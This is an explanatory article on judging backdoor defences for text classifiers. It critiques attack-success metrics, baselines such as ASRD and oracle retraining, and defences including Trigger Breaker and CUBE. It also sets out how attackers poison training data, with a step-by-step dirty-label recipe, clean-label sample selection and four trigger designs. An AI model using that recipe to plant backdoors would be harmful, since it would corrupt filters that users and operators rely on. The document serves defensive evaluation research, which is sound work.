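# Telling backdoor removal from semantic damage in defended text classifiers

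## What a backdoored text classifier is and why its scores are ambiguous

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or hateful or harmless comment. A backdoored text classifier works normally on ordinary text but assigns a label chosen by an attacker whenever the text contains a hidden signal, called the trigger. The trigger may be a nonsense word, a stock sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a style of writing. Attackers usually plant the backdoor through the training data. The people who train the model can easily miss it, since many use third-party datasets and pre-trained models and check only the resulting model's accuracy on ordinary text.

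Researchers judge the many proposed defences mostly by how far they lower the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered texts that still get the attacker's label. Neither a low nor a high ASR proves whether a defence removed the backdoor, because the ASR can change for reasons unconnected with any backdoor. A trigger can change what a sentence says, and a defence can garble the text or damage the model.

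### How an attacker poisons the training data

An early attack by Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, shows the procedure at its simplest. Their classifier, a neural network that processes text word by word, learned from 10,000 film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The attacker

1. chooses a target label, here "positive";
2. takes some negative reviews from the training set, say 100 of them, and inserts a fixed sentence at a random place in each;
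3. changes the label of those reviews to "positive";
4. adds them to the training data and leaves the rest to the victim, who trains the model in the usual way.

Those 100 altered reviews made up 1% of the training set, a share called the poison rate. With a 15-word trigger sentence, the model called 95.47% of triggered negative reviews positive. With a five-word trigger at the same poison rate, the figure was 81.96%. The model trained with the 15-word trigger was 84.37% accurate on ordinary reviews, compared with 84.50% for a model trained on the untouched data.

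The mathematics of training explains why so few examples are enough. Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make a total penalty as small as possible. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the penalty on a poisoned dataset as a sum of two parts:

> Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over the clean texts + Σ L(f(x\*; θ), t) over the poisoned texts

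Here f(x; θ) is the model's output for text x, y is the correct label, x\* is a text with the trigger added, t is the target label, and L measures how far the output is from the label. The left-hand sum is small when the model classifies clean texts correctly. The right-hand sum shrinks only if the model gives the label t to texts whose content fits another label. Those texts all contain the trigger, so a model that ties the trigger to t can lower the right-hand sum while barely raising the left-hand one.

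This was a dirty-label attack because the altered reviews carried a wrong label. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, study the clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to texts that already have the target label, without changing any labels. Inspecting the data therefore reveals no mislabelled text. The backdoor is weaker, however, because the content of these texts already accounts for their label, so the model learns to rely less on the trigger. Kirci and Gursoy recover some of the lost strength by poisoning the texts that a stand-in model rates least typical of the target class. Mixed-label attacks pick texts at random, regardless of label. The type of attack affects how to interpret the ASR, because the weaker the backdoor, the larger the part of the ASR that may come from something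 other than the backdoor.

Poison rates vary too. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) tuned the rate for the highest ASR that kept the drop in accuracy on ordinary text below 2%, and ended at 20% or 30% of the training set. They also distinguish backdoors from an older kind of data poisoning that only aims to make a model worse. A routine accuracy check exposes that older kind but not a good backdoor.

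### The four standard triggers

Most experiments on defences draw on the same four families of trigger. Two of them insert something into the text and two rewrite it.

BadNet began as an attack on image classifiers whose trigger could be a single white pixel in the corner of a picture. The text version inserts a rare, meaningless token such as "cf" or "bb". Dai and Chen's AddSent attack, which some papers call InsertSent, inserts a fixed sentence. The usual example is "I watched this 3D movie".

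SynBkd, the attack introduced in *Hidden Killer*, uses grammar as the trigger. The attacker counts how often each of twenty sentence templates occurs in the training data and picks the rarest, which in the paper's three datasets was a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A paraphrasing network then rewrites texts to fit that template. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Qi and colleagues discard paraphrases from the training data if they repeat words or if a language model assigns them a low probability, but neither rule checks whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

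StyleBkd, introduced by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Mind the Style of Text!*, rewrites the whole text in a chosen style, such as that of the Bible or romantic poetry. The attacker first tests which style the victim model can most easily tell from ordinary text, and uses that one. During training, the attacker adds a second task, telling poisoned texts from normal ones, to strengthen the model's memory of the style. The attack relies on an assumption stated in the paper, that style is irrelevant to most classification tasks and that the rewriting model preserves properties such as sentiment.

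Later work has largely taken that assumption over. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes both the syntactic and the style trigger as preserving meaning, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes the syntactic one in the same way. Looking at actual rewrites makes it harder to accept. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, built a toolkit called OpenBackdoor that implements twelve attacks, and its documentation applies each of them to the same film review, a "well-shot but badly written tale" about a future full of dragons. The four standard triggers leave it like this:

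| Attack | What happens to the review | Evidence for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | "mn" appears before "a future" | intact |
| AddSent | "I watch this 3D movie" lands in the middle of a phrase | intact |
| SynBkd | it now opens "although the story of the war was destroyed" | gone |
| StyleBkd | "badly written" becomes "grievously written" | reworded but present |

The syntactic version mentions a war that the original did not, loses both "well-shot" and "badly written", and contains no judgement of the film. If "positive" is the target label and a classifier calls this text positive, the test records a successful attack, even though a careful human reader would have no good reason to call the text negative. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the usual description of the trigger does not hold for every text.

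Attacks with the same name can also use different triggers. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning*, the AddSent trigger is the four-word sequence that occurs most often in the poisoned texts, and the program picks the BadNet tokens automatically too. The "AddSent" results in two papers may therefore come from different inserted words, with different effects on the meaning of a review.

### The two scores

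Clean accuracy is the accuracy of the model on ordinary test texts without the trigger. Write M(x) for the label that the model gives to text x, and y for the correct one:

> clean accuracy = (number of test texts with M(x) = y) / (number of test texts)

For the ASR, let g(x) be the text x after someone has added the trigger, t the target label, and B the set of test texts whose original label is not t. The definition that Kirci and Gursoy give comes to this:

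> ASR = (number of texts in B with M(g(x)) = t) / (number of texts in B)

Restricting the measurement to B keeps correct answers from counting as attack successes. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and the target label is "positive". A model that has no backdoor, ignores the trigger and classifies 90% of each class correctly will label 900 positive reviews and 100 negative ones "positive". Its apparent success rate is 50% over all 2,000 reviews, although 900 of the 1,000 counted successes are correct answers. The rate is 10% over the negative reviews alone.

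That 10% remains, however, and it has nothing to do with an attack. In a two-label task, every mistake on a text in B lands on the target label because it is the only wrong label. ASR is then the error rate on triggered non-target texts, whatever caused the errors. In a task with four labels, such as sorting news into world, sports, business and technology, ASR can be lower than that error rate, since the model may pick a wrong label that is not the target.

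The formula also defines success by the original label of x rather than the correct label of g(x). If the rewriting turns a negative sentence into a positive one, a model that classifies the result correctly raises the ASR.

### Why a triggered text may get the target label

Cui and colleagues write that adding a trigger can change a prediction by activating the backdoor or by changing the meaning of the text. Dividing these two possibilities into four helps when judging defences.

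Researchers want to measure the learned backdoor. In this case, the text still deserves its original label, and a model trained on clean data would probably give it that label, but the poisoned model gives the target label because it has learned to react to the trigger.

The trigger can also change the correct label by altering or removing the meaning on which the label depends, as in the dragon review. Even a perfect classifier would be scored as failing on such a text. Inserted triggers can do this as well as rewritten ones. For example, adding "I love this movie" to a negative review would sway many models that had never seen a poisoned example. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change the true label of sentences in the same way, and Cheng and colleagues warn that shifts in meaning lead researchers to overestimate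 attacks.

Distribution shift is a separate problem, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The correct label stays the same, but the text is so unlike the training data that the model errs. For example, a classifier trained on modern reviews may mislabel a film review written in biblical English. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi and colleagues also attacked an unpoisoned classifier built on BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model. They rewrote film-review sentences in different styles, and the attack succeeded in 91.47% of cases. That figure overstates the effect of a single rewrite, because the attack could try several styles and several versions of each, and needed only one to work. Some of the rewrites may also have changed the correct label. Still, the result suggests that style can affect an unpoisoned model's predictions.

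Finally, an apparent success may be ordinary error, meaning the model would have misclassified the text without the trigger. Dai and Chen's clean model misclassified 15.5% of its test reviews. If those errors were spread evenly across the two classes, roughly 15 of every 100 negative reviews would have counted as successes with no trigger inserted. At their lowest poison rate, 0.5%, the five-word trigger had an ASR of 57.52%, and ordinary error could account for about a quarter of that. Their results table leaves the clean model's ASR blank.

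These causes can overlap on a single text, and their effect on the ASR depends on the attacker's target label. If strange phrasing tends to push a model towards "negative", the same rewrites will raise the ASR when the target is "negative" and lower it when the target is "positive". *Hidden Killer* cites earlier work to say that the choice of target label hardly affects attack results. That is plausible when the ASR is close to 100%, because the backdoor then outweighs other influences, but it is much less safe to assume for the 20 or 30% that may remain after a defence.

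### Why the ASR may fall after a defence

Some defences remove texts that seem poisoned from the training data and train a new model on the rest. Others work on the inputs to a trained model, either deleting or rewriting whatever looks like a trigger or refusing to classify suspicious texts. A third group changes the model's weights, for example by pruning (switching off parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor) or by further training meant to make the model unlearn its reaction to the trigger. Other methods only detect whether a model has a backdoor, so that nobody deploys it, and don't change the model's ASR.

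Every defence that works lowers the ASR. The reverse does not hold, because a fall in the ASR can mean any of the following:

- The backdoor is gone. The trigger still reaches the model, and the model no longer reacts to it. Filtering and weight repair both aim at this.
- The defence has stripped the trigger from the input. The backdoor is still in the weights, and it will fire again on any trigger that gets through the cleaning step.
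- The defence has rejected the input. OpenBackdoor counts a triggered text that a detector catches as a failed attack, so a detector that refused every text would bring the ASR to zero. It would also make the classifier useless.
- The model now avoids the target label. By the formula above, a model that never gives the label t has an ASR of exactly zero, whatever else has become of it.

Stripping and rejecting can be good outcomes for someone running a spam filter, because they protect the system as long as the cleaning or detection step stays in place. But they don't make the model safe to pass on without that step, so a paper that reports them as backdoor removal claims too much.

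Clean accuracy is the usual safeguard against the last possibility, though a weak one. On a balanced two-label test, a model that never predicts "positive" drops to 50% accuracy, which is easy to notice. But if only a tenth of the test texts have the target label, never predicting it lowers accuracy by at most ten points, and predicting it less often than before lowers accuracy by less. Pruning or heavy retraining could plausibly make a model predict the target label less often while also weakening the backdoor somewhat, and both effects would appear as a single drop in ASR.

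It is just as easy to mistake complete removal of the backdoor for a partial failure. If the test set contains many rewrites like the dragon review, the repaired model will still give the target label to a good share of them. A defence that rewrites its inputs may also add damage of its own by obscuring evidence that the trigger had left intact.

The meaning of a 30% attack success rate (ASR) after a defence therefore depends on how a model of the same kind, trained without poisoned examples, scores on the same texts. If this clean-trained model also scores 30%, the ASR gives no sign that a backdoor remains. If it scores 5%, there are 25 points to explain. The clean-trained model's score is the baseline ASR, which is not negligible. Cui and colleagues found values around 20%. The excess ASR is the defended model's ASR minus this baseline, so calculating it requires knowing what the same texts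 would have scored with no backdoor.

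## Comparing with a clean-trained model: style and syntax triggers

In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues measured the baseline ASR for the syntactic and style triggers. They report that a clean-trained model gives the attacker's label to about four in five film-review sentences rewritten in biblical style.

They start from a clean training set and make a second copy in which some texts carry the trigger and the target label. One model learns from the clean set and another of the same architecture learns from the poisoned copy. Both then classify a single triggered test set. Shen and colleagues call the distance between the two models' rates the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

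> ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean-trained model)|

If the trigger changes a sentence's meaning or makes the sentence too strange for a classifier to handle, both models receive the same damaged text, and the subtraction removes most of the damage's effect. The remainder is an estimate of what the poisoning added.

Other baselines remove fewer of the errors that the backdoor didn't cause. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on backdoors in image models, reports a "net increase", which is the share of triggered images that a model assigns to the target label minus the share it assigns there without the trigger. This removes ordinary errors but not those that the trigger would cause in an unpoisoned model, which may outnumber the ordinary ones when the trigger is a rewrite of the text.

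### Baselines for words, syntax and style

The experiments use four datasets. SST-2 holds film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, OLID covers offensive language, AG's News sorts stories into four topics, and a hate-speech set separates hateful comments from harmless ones. These are some of the results for BERT, in per cent, with the ASRD worked out by subtraction:

| Trigger | Dataset | Clean-trained | Poisoned | ASRD |
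|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | SST-2 | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Syntax | SST-2 | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Syntax | OLID | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
| Syntax | AG's News | 6.02 | 94.09 | 88.07 |
| Bible style | SST-2 | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 |
| Poetry style | Hate speech | 88.55 | 90.04 | 1.49 |

The rare word has almost no effect on a clean-trained model. The unpoisoned BERT in *Mind the Style of Text!* misclassified 8.29% of ordinary SST-2 sentences, so the rare-word baseline of 8.92% is about what ordinary mistakes would give. Syntactic rewrites seem to have similarly little effect on OLID and AG's News. On SST-2, though, a clean-trained model gives the target label to a quarter of them.

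Shen and colleagues call an overestimate significant when the baseline is more than a quarter of the poisoned model's ASR. Syntax on SST-2 is just over this threshold, at 26%, while the Bible style reaches 84%. They also claim in their abstract that the backdoor is not the main reason for the high ASR of either attack. The style figures support this claim, but the syntax figures mostly don't, since with BERT the poisoning accounts for at least 72 points on all three datasets.

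The only syntax result that comes close is for an LSTM, an older and weaker kind of network. Its ASR on SST-2 rises from a baseline of 47.59% to 93.08%. BERT's baseline for the same attack and dataset was 25.46%. A sentence's correct label does not depend on which model classifies it, so changed labels cannot explain the 22-point gap between the two clean-trained models on the same texts. At least one of them, probably the LSTM, must be misclassifying some of the texts. A baseline measured on one architecture therefore can't be used to judge another.

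Researchers still quote the uncorrected numbers. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* cites an ASR above 90% for the style trigger without a baseline. According to *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), the emphasis on high ASR has also influenced how researchers design and evaluate defences.

Across four styles and three models, the ASRD on the hate-speech dataset ranges from 0.18 to 4.57 points. Shen and colleagues put it at about 1%, conclude that the style attack there does not count as a backdoor attack, and leave the dataset out when they test defences. Leaving it out is sensible in practice, because a defence that removed the backdoor completely and one that did nothing would both end up within a few points of the baseline, and the test could not tell them apart. However, the low ASRD does not show that the poisoned model had no backdoor, because a baseline near 90% can hide one.

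### Two explanations for the high baseline

Shen and colleagues suggest that a clean-trained model gives the target label so often because any trigger that rewrites the text risks causing a distribution shift and changing the correct label.

For distribution shift they rely on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words it is

> perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wordᵢ | the words before it) )

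and a high value marks a text unlike those the language model learned from. With this test they class 21.1% of the SST-2 test set in poetry style as out of distribution.

There is decent evidence that the method suits this purpose. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, used 14 pairs of datasets to compare it with methods based on a classifier's own confidence. Perplexity-type methods did better when the background of the text had shifted, which roughly describes a change of style, and worse when the meaning had shifted. No method worked well in all cases.

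But the 21.1% is weak evidence. It depends on the cut-off, which Shen and colleagues do not give, and they don't report whether the flagged sentences are the ones the clean-trained model got wrong. It is also too small to explain the baseline for poetry style on SST-2 with BERT, which is 79.45%. Even if the model had failed on every flagged sentence, 58 points would still need another cause. Perplexity could be missing sentences that are fluent but still unfamiliar to the classifier. The judges whom Qi and colleagues asked to pick out machine-distorted sentences mostly failed to spot the style rewrites, so this is possible, but the perplexity test gives no evidence of it.

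The other explanation is that rewriting changed the correct label. To look for such cases, Shen and colleagues used Area Under the Margin (AUM), a statistic that Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, devised for finding mislabelled training examples. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) writes it out as

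> AUM(x, ỹ) = (1/T) Σₜ [ zₜ(x, ỹ) − the largest zₜ(x, i) for any other label i ]

Here ỹ is the label that the dataset gives x, zₜ is the model's raw score for a label after training pass t, and T is the number of passes. The margin is usually positive when the label is right, because similar examples help the model learn it. If the label is wrong, training on similar examples raises the score of a different label, so the average margin stays low or negative.

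AUM describes how a model learns an example during training. Models don't train on the test set, and Shen and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the statistic to it. They acknowledge that AUM makes errors, and they inspected by hand the sentences it selected. They publish four sentences but don't report how many they inspected or how many had changed.

The four sentences are not very convincing either. "This is the great work of polanski" is plainly positive, but the table leaves out the original sentence, so a reader cannot check that it was negative. The attacker's label is "positive" for two of the four and "negative" for the other two, including "this is the lame horror, but it is lame". An attack of this kind has one target label, and in the original style attack on SST-2 it was "positive". The two sentences labeled "negative" must come from another run or from a mistake.

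Qi and colleagues themselves provide better evidence that style transfer can reverse sentiment. They had people check 200 style rewrites that had fooled an unpoisoned model, and only 49.5% had kept their sentiment. The share that kept it is probably higher among ordinary rewrites, since these were selected for fooling a model, but only human relabelling of the triggered test set can measure it.

### How far to trust the style figures

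Even together, the two explanations do not easily account for a baseline of 80%. SST-2 has two labels, so if a rewrite removed every sign of sentiment, an unbiased classifier would label about half the results positive. To reach 80%, the biblical style has to push sentences towards "positive". It may do so, since a classifier could well treat lofty language as praise. One of Qi and colleagues' examples turns praise for a "stunning lyrical work" into "a mighty work of the lord". The same explanation is harder to accept for AG's News, which has four labels. There the clean-trained BERT gives the target label ("World" in the original attack) to 83.27% of stories in Bible style.

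An older result makes that number look odd. Qi and colleagues attacked an unpoisoned BERT on AG's News with style rewrites and succeeded in 58.36% of cases. They could try up to 50 versions of each story in five styles, and any wrong label counted as a success. A single rewrite in a single style, which has to produce one particular label, should succeed less often. The two experiments don't use exactly the same stories, but that difference seems unlikely to reverse the order.

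There are other oddities in the table of style results:

- All nine poisoned-model figures for the Bible style match the nine that Qi and colleagues had published, to two decimals. Separately trained networks rarely agree so closely. If Shen and colleagues took those numbers from the earlier paper and measured only the clean-trained models themselves, the two models may have seen different rewrites, because the style-transfer program gives different output for different random seeds.
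- On AG's News, the clean-trained figures for the Bible and poetry styles differ by exactly 1.00, 1.00 and 2.00 points for the three models.
- The definition of ASR in the paper does not state that texts which already had the target label were left out. Keeping them in would raise the baseline.

These doubts make 80% a poor number to reuse, though they don't prove that the baselines are wrong. Cui and colleagues later found a much lower baseline for the style trigger. The syntax and rare-word figures don't raise the same doubts, and measuring a baseline would be worthwhile even without the style results. If baselines can differ this much between two sets of experiments, researchers should measure their own rather than take one from a published table.

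### Trigger Breaker

Shen and colleagues also propose a defence, Trigger Breaker, and evaluate it using ASRD. Trigger Breaker combines two changes to training and is meant for people who must train on data that may contain poisoned examples.

The first is mixup. The encoder, the part of the model that turns a text into a list of numbers (its embedding), processes two training texts. The method then averages their embeddings, v₁ and v₂, and their labels, y₁ and y₂:

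> v = (1 − λ)v₁ + λv₂ and y = (1 − λ)y₁ + λy₂, with λ = 0.5

The classifier learns from blended examples. When a poisoned text labelled "positive" is blended with an ordinary negative one, the trigger is diluted and the label falls halfway between positive and negative, which weakens the association between the trigger and the target label.

The second change shuffles all the words of a sentence at random, which destroys any syntactic template. A poisoned sentence becomes a jumble with a wrong label. It is still bad training data, but the model learns nothing about subordinate clauses from it.

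For BERT under the syntactic attack, the defence lowers the ASRD on SST-2 from 72.72 to 17.66. Mixup alone lowers it to 22.12 and shuffling alone to 22.00. With the defence, the ASRD falls from 95.43 to 23.07 on OLID and from 88.07 to 27.65 on AG's News. For the Bible style on SST-2, it falls from 14.72 to 2.14. Clean accuracy with the defence is 90.54% on SST-2 under the syntactic attack, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for the undefended model, so the defence's effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

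Shuffling alone lowers the ASRD for the Bible style to 3.14, which is a little puzzling because biblical style depends partly on vocabulary, and words like "thereof" are still there after shuffling. Perhaps word order mattered more to that backdoor than one would guess, or perhaps training on shuffled sentences changed how the model treats odd text in general, with or without the trigger. The ASRD is not enough to tell these two explanations apart.

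Shen and colleagues compare their defence with ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. In their tables, ONION has almost no effect on the attacks, and they explain that style and syntax triggers leave no odd word to delete. That is plausible, but the numbers are strange. In 25 of 30 rows, the ASRD listed for ONION equals the undefended difference to two decimals. For syntax on SST-2, for example, it is 72.72, which is 98.18 − 25.46. Four of the other five rows differ from the undefended value in only one digit, such as 5.15 instead of 6.15, which looks more like a typo than a measurement.

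A defence that rewrites the input would normally change at least a few predictions. When Qi and colleagues ran ONION against their style attack, the ASR changed in eight of nine cases, usually by a few tenths of a point and once by more than six points. Shen and colleagues do not explain the match. The ONION column is safest to read as a baseline from before Trigger Breaker was applied. It still shows how far the ASRD fell, but it is not evidence that Trigger Breaker outperformed ONION.

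### Where the difference can mislead

Shen and colleagues report the ASRD after the defence, not the ASR. Suppose they used the same clean-trained reference model, whose baseline ASR for syntax on SST-2 is 25.46%. Because the ASRD is an absolute value, an ASRD of 17.66 could then come from either of two defended models. One has an ASR of 43.12% and still has much of its backdoor. The other has an ASR of 7.80%, well below the baseline, either because it handles unusual syntax better or because it now predicts "positive" less often.

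Because an ASR cannot be negative, the defended model's ASR on the other two datasets must be about 26.8% (OLID) and 33.7% (AG's News). By Trigger Breaker's own measure, it weakened the syntactic backdoor on those datasets but did not remove it. Excess ASR avoids the ambiguity because it keeps its sign.

Training the reference model with the same defence would be better still. Mixup and shuffling may change how even a clean-trained model responds to odd sentences. If they do, the baseline from an undefended model will differ from the score of a defended model without a backdoor.

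A high baseline also limits the ASRD, which can never exceed 100 minus the baseline. For the poetry style on hate speech, it could not have exceeded 11.45 points, however strong the backdoor. The Bible style on SST-2 reached 14.72 of a possible 20.02 points, or 74%. By that measure it is a fairly effective backdoor, tested on texts that the clean model already mostly misclassified. Shen and colleagues rank the syntactic attack as far stronger than the style attack, but part of that ranking comes from the difference in the maximum ASRD each could reach.

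Two overall rates also don't show which texts changed label. For the poetry style on hate speech, the rate is 88.55% for the clean-trained model and 90.04% for the poisoned one. The poisoned model may agree with the clean-trained one on nearly everything and flip another 1.49% of the texts. Or it may flip every text that the clean-trained model got right, 11.45% of the set, and get right another 9.96% that the clean-trained model missed. That extreme is unlikely, but the totals are consistent with it and with anything in between. The totals are more likely to mislead after a defence, because retraining can make a model better at handling odd text while some of the backdoor survives. The two effects then cancel, leaving the excess ASR near zero. Comparing the two models' labels text by text would expose this.

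The last difficulty is random variation between training runs. Two clean-trained models that differ only in their random starting point will not score exactly the same on a triggered test set, and Shen and colleagues report a single figure for each combination. The absolute value in ASRD adds to the problem by making every random difference positive. If the gap between two clean training runs varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, their average ASRD will be about 1.6 points, even with no backdoor in either model. After Trigger Breaker, the style ASRDs on SST-2 lie between 1.07 and 3.69. Some of these may be remnants of a backdoor and some may be noise. Training several clean models and reporting the spread of their scores would help distinguish the two.

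### Whether the reason for a flip matters

An attacker who wants a hateful comment to pass a filter might not care whether it passes because of a backdoor or because the filter misclassifies verse. From that perspective, raw ASR is the right measure of the threat, and subtracting a baseline makes a dangerous attack look weak.

Shen and colleagues reply by separating backdoor attacks from adversarial ones, in which the attacker leaves the training alone and alters the input until an ordinary model gets it wrong. They want researchers to judge a new method by ASRD if it is presented as a backdoor attack, and by whether its raw ASR competes with the best adversarial attacks, such as TextFooler and FGPM, if it is presented as an adversarial one. A method that combines backdoor and adversarial effects will naturally have a higher raw ASR than one that relies on a single effect, so raw ASR is a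 poor measure of how good the backdoor is.

Qi and colleagues had already made part of that comparison. Their adversarial attack fooled an unpoisoned BERT in 91.47% of cases by rewriting text in a different style, while syntactic paraphrasing succeeded in only 52.84% in the same tests. An attacker who can query the model repeatedly may therefore gain little from also poisoning the training data. An attacker with only one attempt gains more, but just 14.72 points by Shen and colleagues' figures.

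The reply settles what a flip should be attributed to, but not whether it does harm, which depends on which of the two sources of the baseline produced it. If a comment is still hateful and gets through because its style confuses the classifier, the attacker has succeeded. Removing a backdoor won't fix this, because the classifier needs to handle unusual style. If the rewriting has taken the hatred out of the comment, the attacker has gained nothing, because the message that gets through is no longer the one they wanted to send. The objection is therefore right about distribution shift and wrong about changed labels, and raw ASR does not distinguish between them.

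Excess ASR is the better guide to whether a defence has removed the backdoor, while raw ASR on texts that have kept their meaning is closer to the failure rate a filter's operator faces. The two can lead to opposite conclusions. After Trigger Breaker, the ASRD for the Bible style on SST-2 is 2.14 points, which looks like a nearly complete repair. If the baseline of 79.98% is right and still applies, the repaired model gives the attacker's label to between 77 and 83% of the rewritten sentences.

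## Retraining without the poisoned examples: the OpenBackdoor defence benchmark

Researchers who poison a training set know which examples they altered, so they can delete those examples, train a new model on the rest and see how often it still gives the target label to triggered texts. Cui and colleagues did this when they compared training-time defences in OpenBackdoor. They call this row of results "Oracle", since no real defender would know which examples to delete.

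### What the oracle model measures

The victim model is BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT. The attack has a poison rate of 10% and is mixed-label, so in a balanced two-label dataset about half of the altered texts already had the target label. The experiments use SST-2, AG's News and HSOL, a set of texts labelled toxic or harmless that is different from the hate-speech set Shen and colleagues used.

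The oracle model starts from the same pre-trained BERT and trains only on the unpoisoned 90% of examples, so it cannot have learned a backdoor. If it still gives the target label to a triggered text, the cause must be a changed meaning, distribution shift or ordinary error. Its ASR therefore estimates the ASR that would remain after a perfect repair.

On SST-2, the oracle models, which are retrained without the poisoned examples, still assign the attacker's target label to 12.28% of sentences with the BadNet trigger and 32.46% of those with the syntactic trigger. Both models also misclassify a little over 9% of ordinary sentences. If those errors fall about evenly on the two classes, BadNet's nonsense word adds around three points to the ordinary error rate and the syntactic rewriting adds about 23. These results don't show how many of those 23 points come from sentences that lost their meaning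 and how many from sentences that only confused the classifier.

The four oracle figures for SST-2 average 22.3%, close to the baseline of around 20% that Cui and colleagues found in a separate experiment with no poisoned examples.

An oracle model is trained on a tenth less data than a model trained on the whole clean set. It is the natural reference for a defence that filters training data, because even a perfect filter would leave only the examples the oracle was trained on. The missing tenth seems to matter little here. Clean accuracy on SST-2 is between 89.68% and 90.83% for the oracle models, compared with 91.10% for a model trained on the full, unpoisoned set. The gap could be larger at a poison rate of 30% or more.

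### How CUBE filters the training data

Cui and colleagues also propose a defence of their own, CUBE. It grew out of a plot of the embeddings that a BadNet-poisoned BERT gives to its training texts. The poisoned texts sat in a cluster of their own, apart from the ordinary positive and negative ones. CUBE tries to find that cluster and discard it:

1. Train a model on the whole untrusted dataset, poison included, and use it to turn every training text into an embedding. CUBE uses RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for this step.
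2. Reduce each embedding to ten numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. Group the results with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones and works out the number of groups itself.
4. For each label, keep the largest cluster and throw away everything else.
5. Train a fresh model on what remains.

The method relies on the poisoned model having learned to treat all triggered texts alike, not on finding suspicious words, so it should work as well for a syntactic template as for a nonsense word. BKI, an older filter that looks for individual words with unusual influence on the predictions, lowers the BadNet ASR on SST-2 to 15.79% but leaves the syntactic attack at 88.49%.

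Keeping the largest cluster makes sense only if clean examples outnumber poisoned ones under each label and the two kinds fall into separate clusters. Otherwise, the filter may keep poisoned texts that fall inside the large clean cluster or discard clean texts that form a small cluster of their own. The results on the other two datasets suggest that CUBE has both problems.

### How much of the removable ASR CUBE removed

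The oracle ASR marks how far a defence could be expected to bring the score down, so a useful measure is the fraction of that distance it covered:

> share removed = (ASR before − ASR after) / (ASR before − oracle ASR)

For CUBE on SST-2, with all figures in per cent or percentage points, it comes to this:

| Trigger | Undefended ASR | ASR with CUBE | Oracle ASR | CUBE minus oracle | Share removed |
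|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 | 15.90 | 12.28 | +3.62 | 96 |
| AddSent | 100 | 24.01 | 15.35 | +8.66 | 90 |
| SynBkd | 86.08 | 45.61 | 32.46 | +13.15 | 75 |
| StyleBkd | 77.30 | 22.43 | 29.02 | −6.59 | 114 |

Comparison with the oracle changes the assessment of CUBE most for the syntactic trigger. CUBE cut that attack's ASR roughly in half, from 86.08% to 45.61%. But a model with no backdoor would still give the target label to about a third of the triggered sentences, so CUBE removed three quarters of what could be removed. The remaining gap of 13 points is still large. Cui and colleagues write that CUBE brings the ASR nearly to the level of the oracle, which is fair for BadNet but rather generous for the syntactic trigger.

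The share can also be negative. RAP is a detector designed to screen inputs, which the benchmark adapts to screen training data. It raised the ASR of the syntactic attack from 86.08% to 93.42%, a share of −14%, probably because it removed clean examples and left most of the poisoned ones, so that poison made up more of the data. Clean accuracy fell from 90.77% to 86.49%, which fits that explanation.

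The 114% for the style trigger obviously can't mean that CUBE removed more than the whole backdoor. It means that the CUBE model gave the target label to fewer triggered sentences than the oracle model did, and there are several ways this could happen:

- Two training runs differ by chance. The table gives one figure per model and no spread, so nobody can say how unusual a gap of 6.59 points would be.
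- CUBE dropped a different set of examples from the oracle. If it discarded odd but clean sentences as well as poisoned ones, the new model may treat biblical English differently for that reason alone.
- The CUBE model may predict the target label less readily on all texts. Its clean accuracy of 91.27%, against 89.68% for the oracle, argues against any severe version of this but does not exclude a mild one.

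A share at or above 100% is good evidence that little of the backdoor survives only if the oracle figure is stable from run to run. If a second oracle run had scored 15% on the same sentences, CUBE's 22.43% would leave about seven points unexplained, and the share would drop to 88%.

The share also becomes unreliable when there is little to remove. With an undefended ASR of 90% and an oracle ASR of 88%, a one-point change in either model's ASR moves the share by about 50 percentage points. Reporting the share next to the excess ASR is safer, because the excess ASR is not this sensitive to small changes.

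### AG's News and HSOL

On AG's News, the oracle ASR is so low that it hardly affects the verdict: 0.89% for BadNet, 0.54% for AddSent, 4.96% for syntax and 5.01% for style. CUBE reaches 0.72%, 0.58%, 5.72% and 4.71% for the same attacks, so every share is between 99 and 101%.

Having four labels probably helps keep the floor low, since many mistakes land on a label other than the target. Topic should also survive a bad paraphrase better than sentiment, because a football report in strange grammar still mentions football.

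CUBE's success on AG's News comes with a loss of clean accuracy, which the ASR does not measure. Under the syntactic attack its clean accuracy is 87.59%, against 91.17% for the oracle, and under the style attack it is 87.38% against 91.08%. A perfect filter would have matched the oracle, so the gap of three to four points probably comes from clean news stories that CUBE discarded.

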